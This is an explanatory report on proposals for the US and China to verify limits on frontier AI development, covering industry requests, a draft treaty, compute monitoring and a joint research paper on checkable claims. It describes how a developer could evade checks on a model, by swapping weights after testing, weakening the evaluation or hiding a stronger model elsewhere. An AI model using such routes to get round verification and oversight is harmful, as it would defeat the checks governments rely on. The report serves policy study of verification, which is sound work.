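Leading figures from all the major AI developers made a similar request on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo argues that verification technology could let the US and China slow down without trusting each other naively.

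The signatories asked only for help in developing tools, which would commit neither their companies nor the government to slowing down. The request is therefore compatible, at least in principle, with Trump's opposition to regulation, and it fits Baker's advice to develop ways of checking chips before there is political will for a treaty. A sceptic could reply that companies lose nothing by supporting research into a future slowdown while they continue to compete. That also seems right, but the research would be useful whatever the signatories' motives.

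The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more ambitious, since it would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, takes an approach between that treaty and a simple exchange of practices. It draws on the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests, as these were harder to verify. The article suggests that the most straightforward way to verify AI limits would be to monitor computing power, and data-centre owners would have to produce records of how they used the chips.

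The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, which continued for decades and allowed nuclear powers to keep developing new weapons. An AI agreement that covered large training runs but not work that is harder to detect would similarly give developers a reason to shift to that work. States might still prefer an incomplete limit to none, as they did in 1963, but they would need to know how much the omitted work mattered.

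### A joint American, Chinese and European paper

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might verify commitments about advanced AI. They begin with lessons from past cooperation, then consider how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims".

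The Shenzhen understanding shows why that step is needed. Two governments could argue indefinitely about whether a particular system meets the goal of "Keep AI under human control". A checkable claim would be much narrower, such as a developer's statement that it ran an agreed hacking test on a model before release, that the model succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts, and that the model now in use has the same weights as the one tested.

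Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verifying such claims, which they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Each seems to have a counterpart among existing methods. METR's work inside Anthropic is a form of oversight, FlashProve produces proofs, and chip registries and network taps monitor infrastructure.

In the example, a developer would have to evade three checks to cheat. A proof could confirm that the released model is the one that took the test, overseers could judge whether the developer had made a real effort to bring out the model's abilities, and data centres could be monitored for a stronger model elsewhere.

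Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could do that research in a way both would trust. Trust matters here because each side has reason to suspect back doors in the other's chips. If engineers from both countries designed a monitoring device together, each side would at least have a chance to look for hidden functions.

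The researchers who wrote the paper do not speak for their governments, so it is not evidence that either government would accept inspection. It does show that researchers from both countries can discuss verification in technical detail and publish the result under their own names. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI systems, which they think may require more ambitious measures than the two governments have discussed so far.
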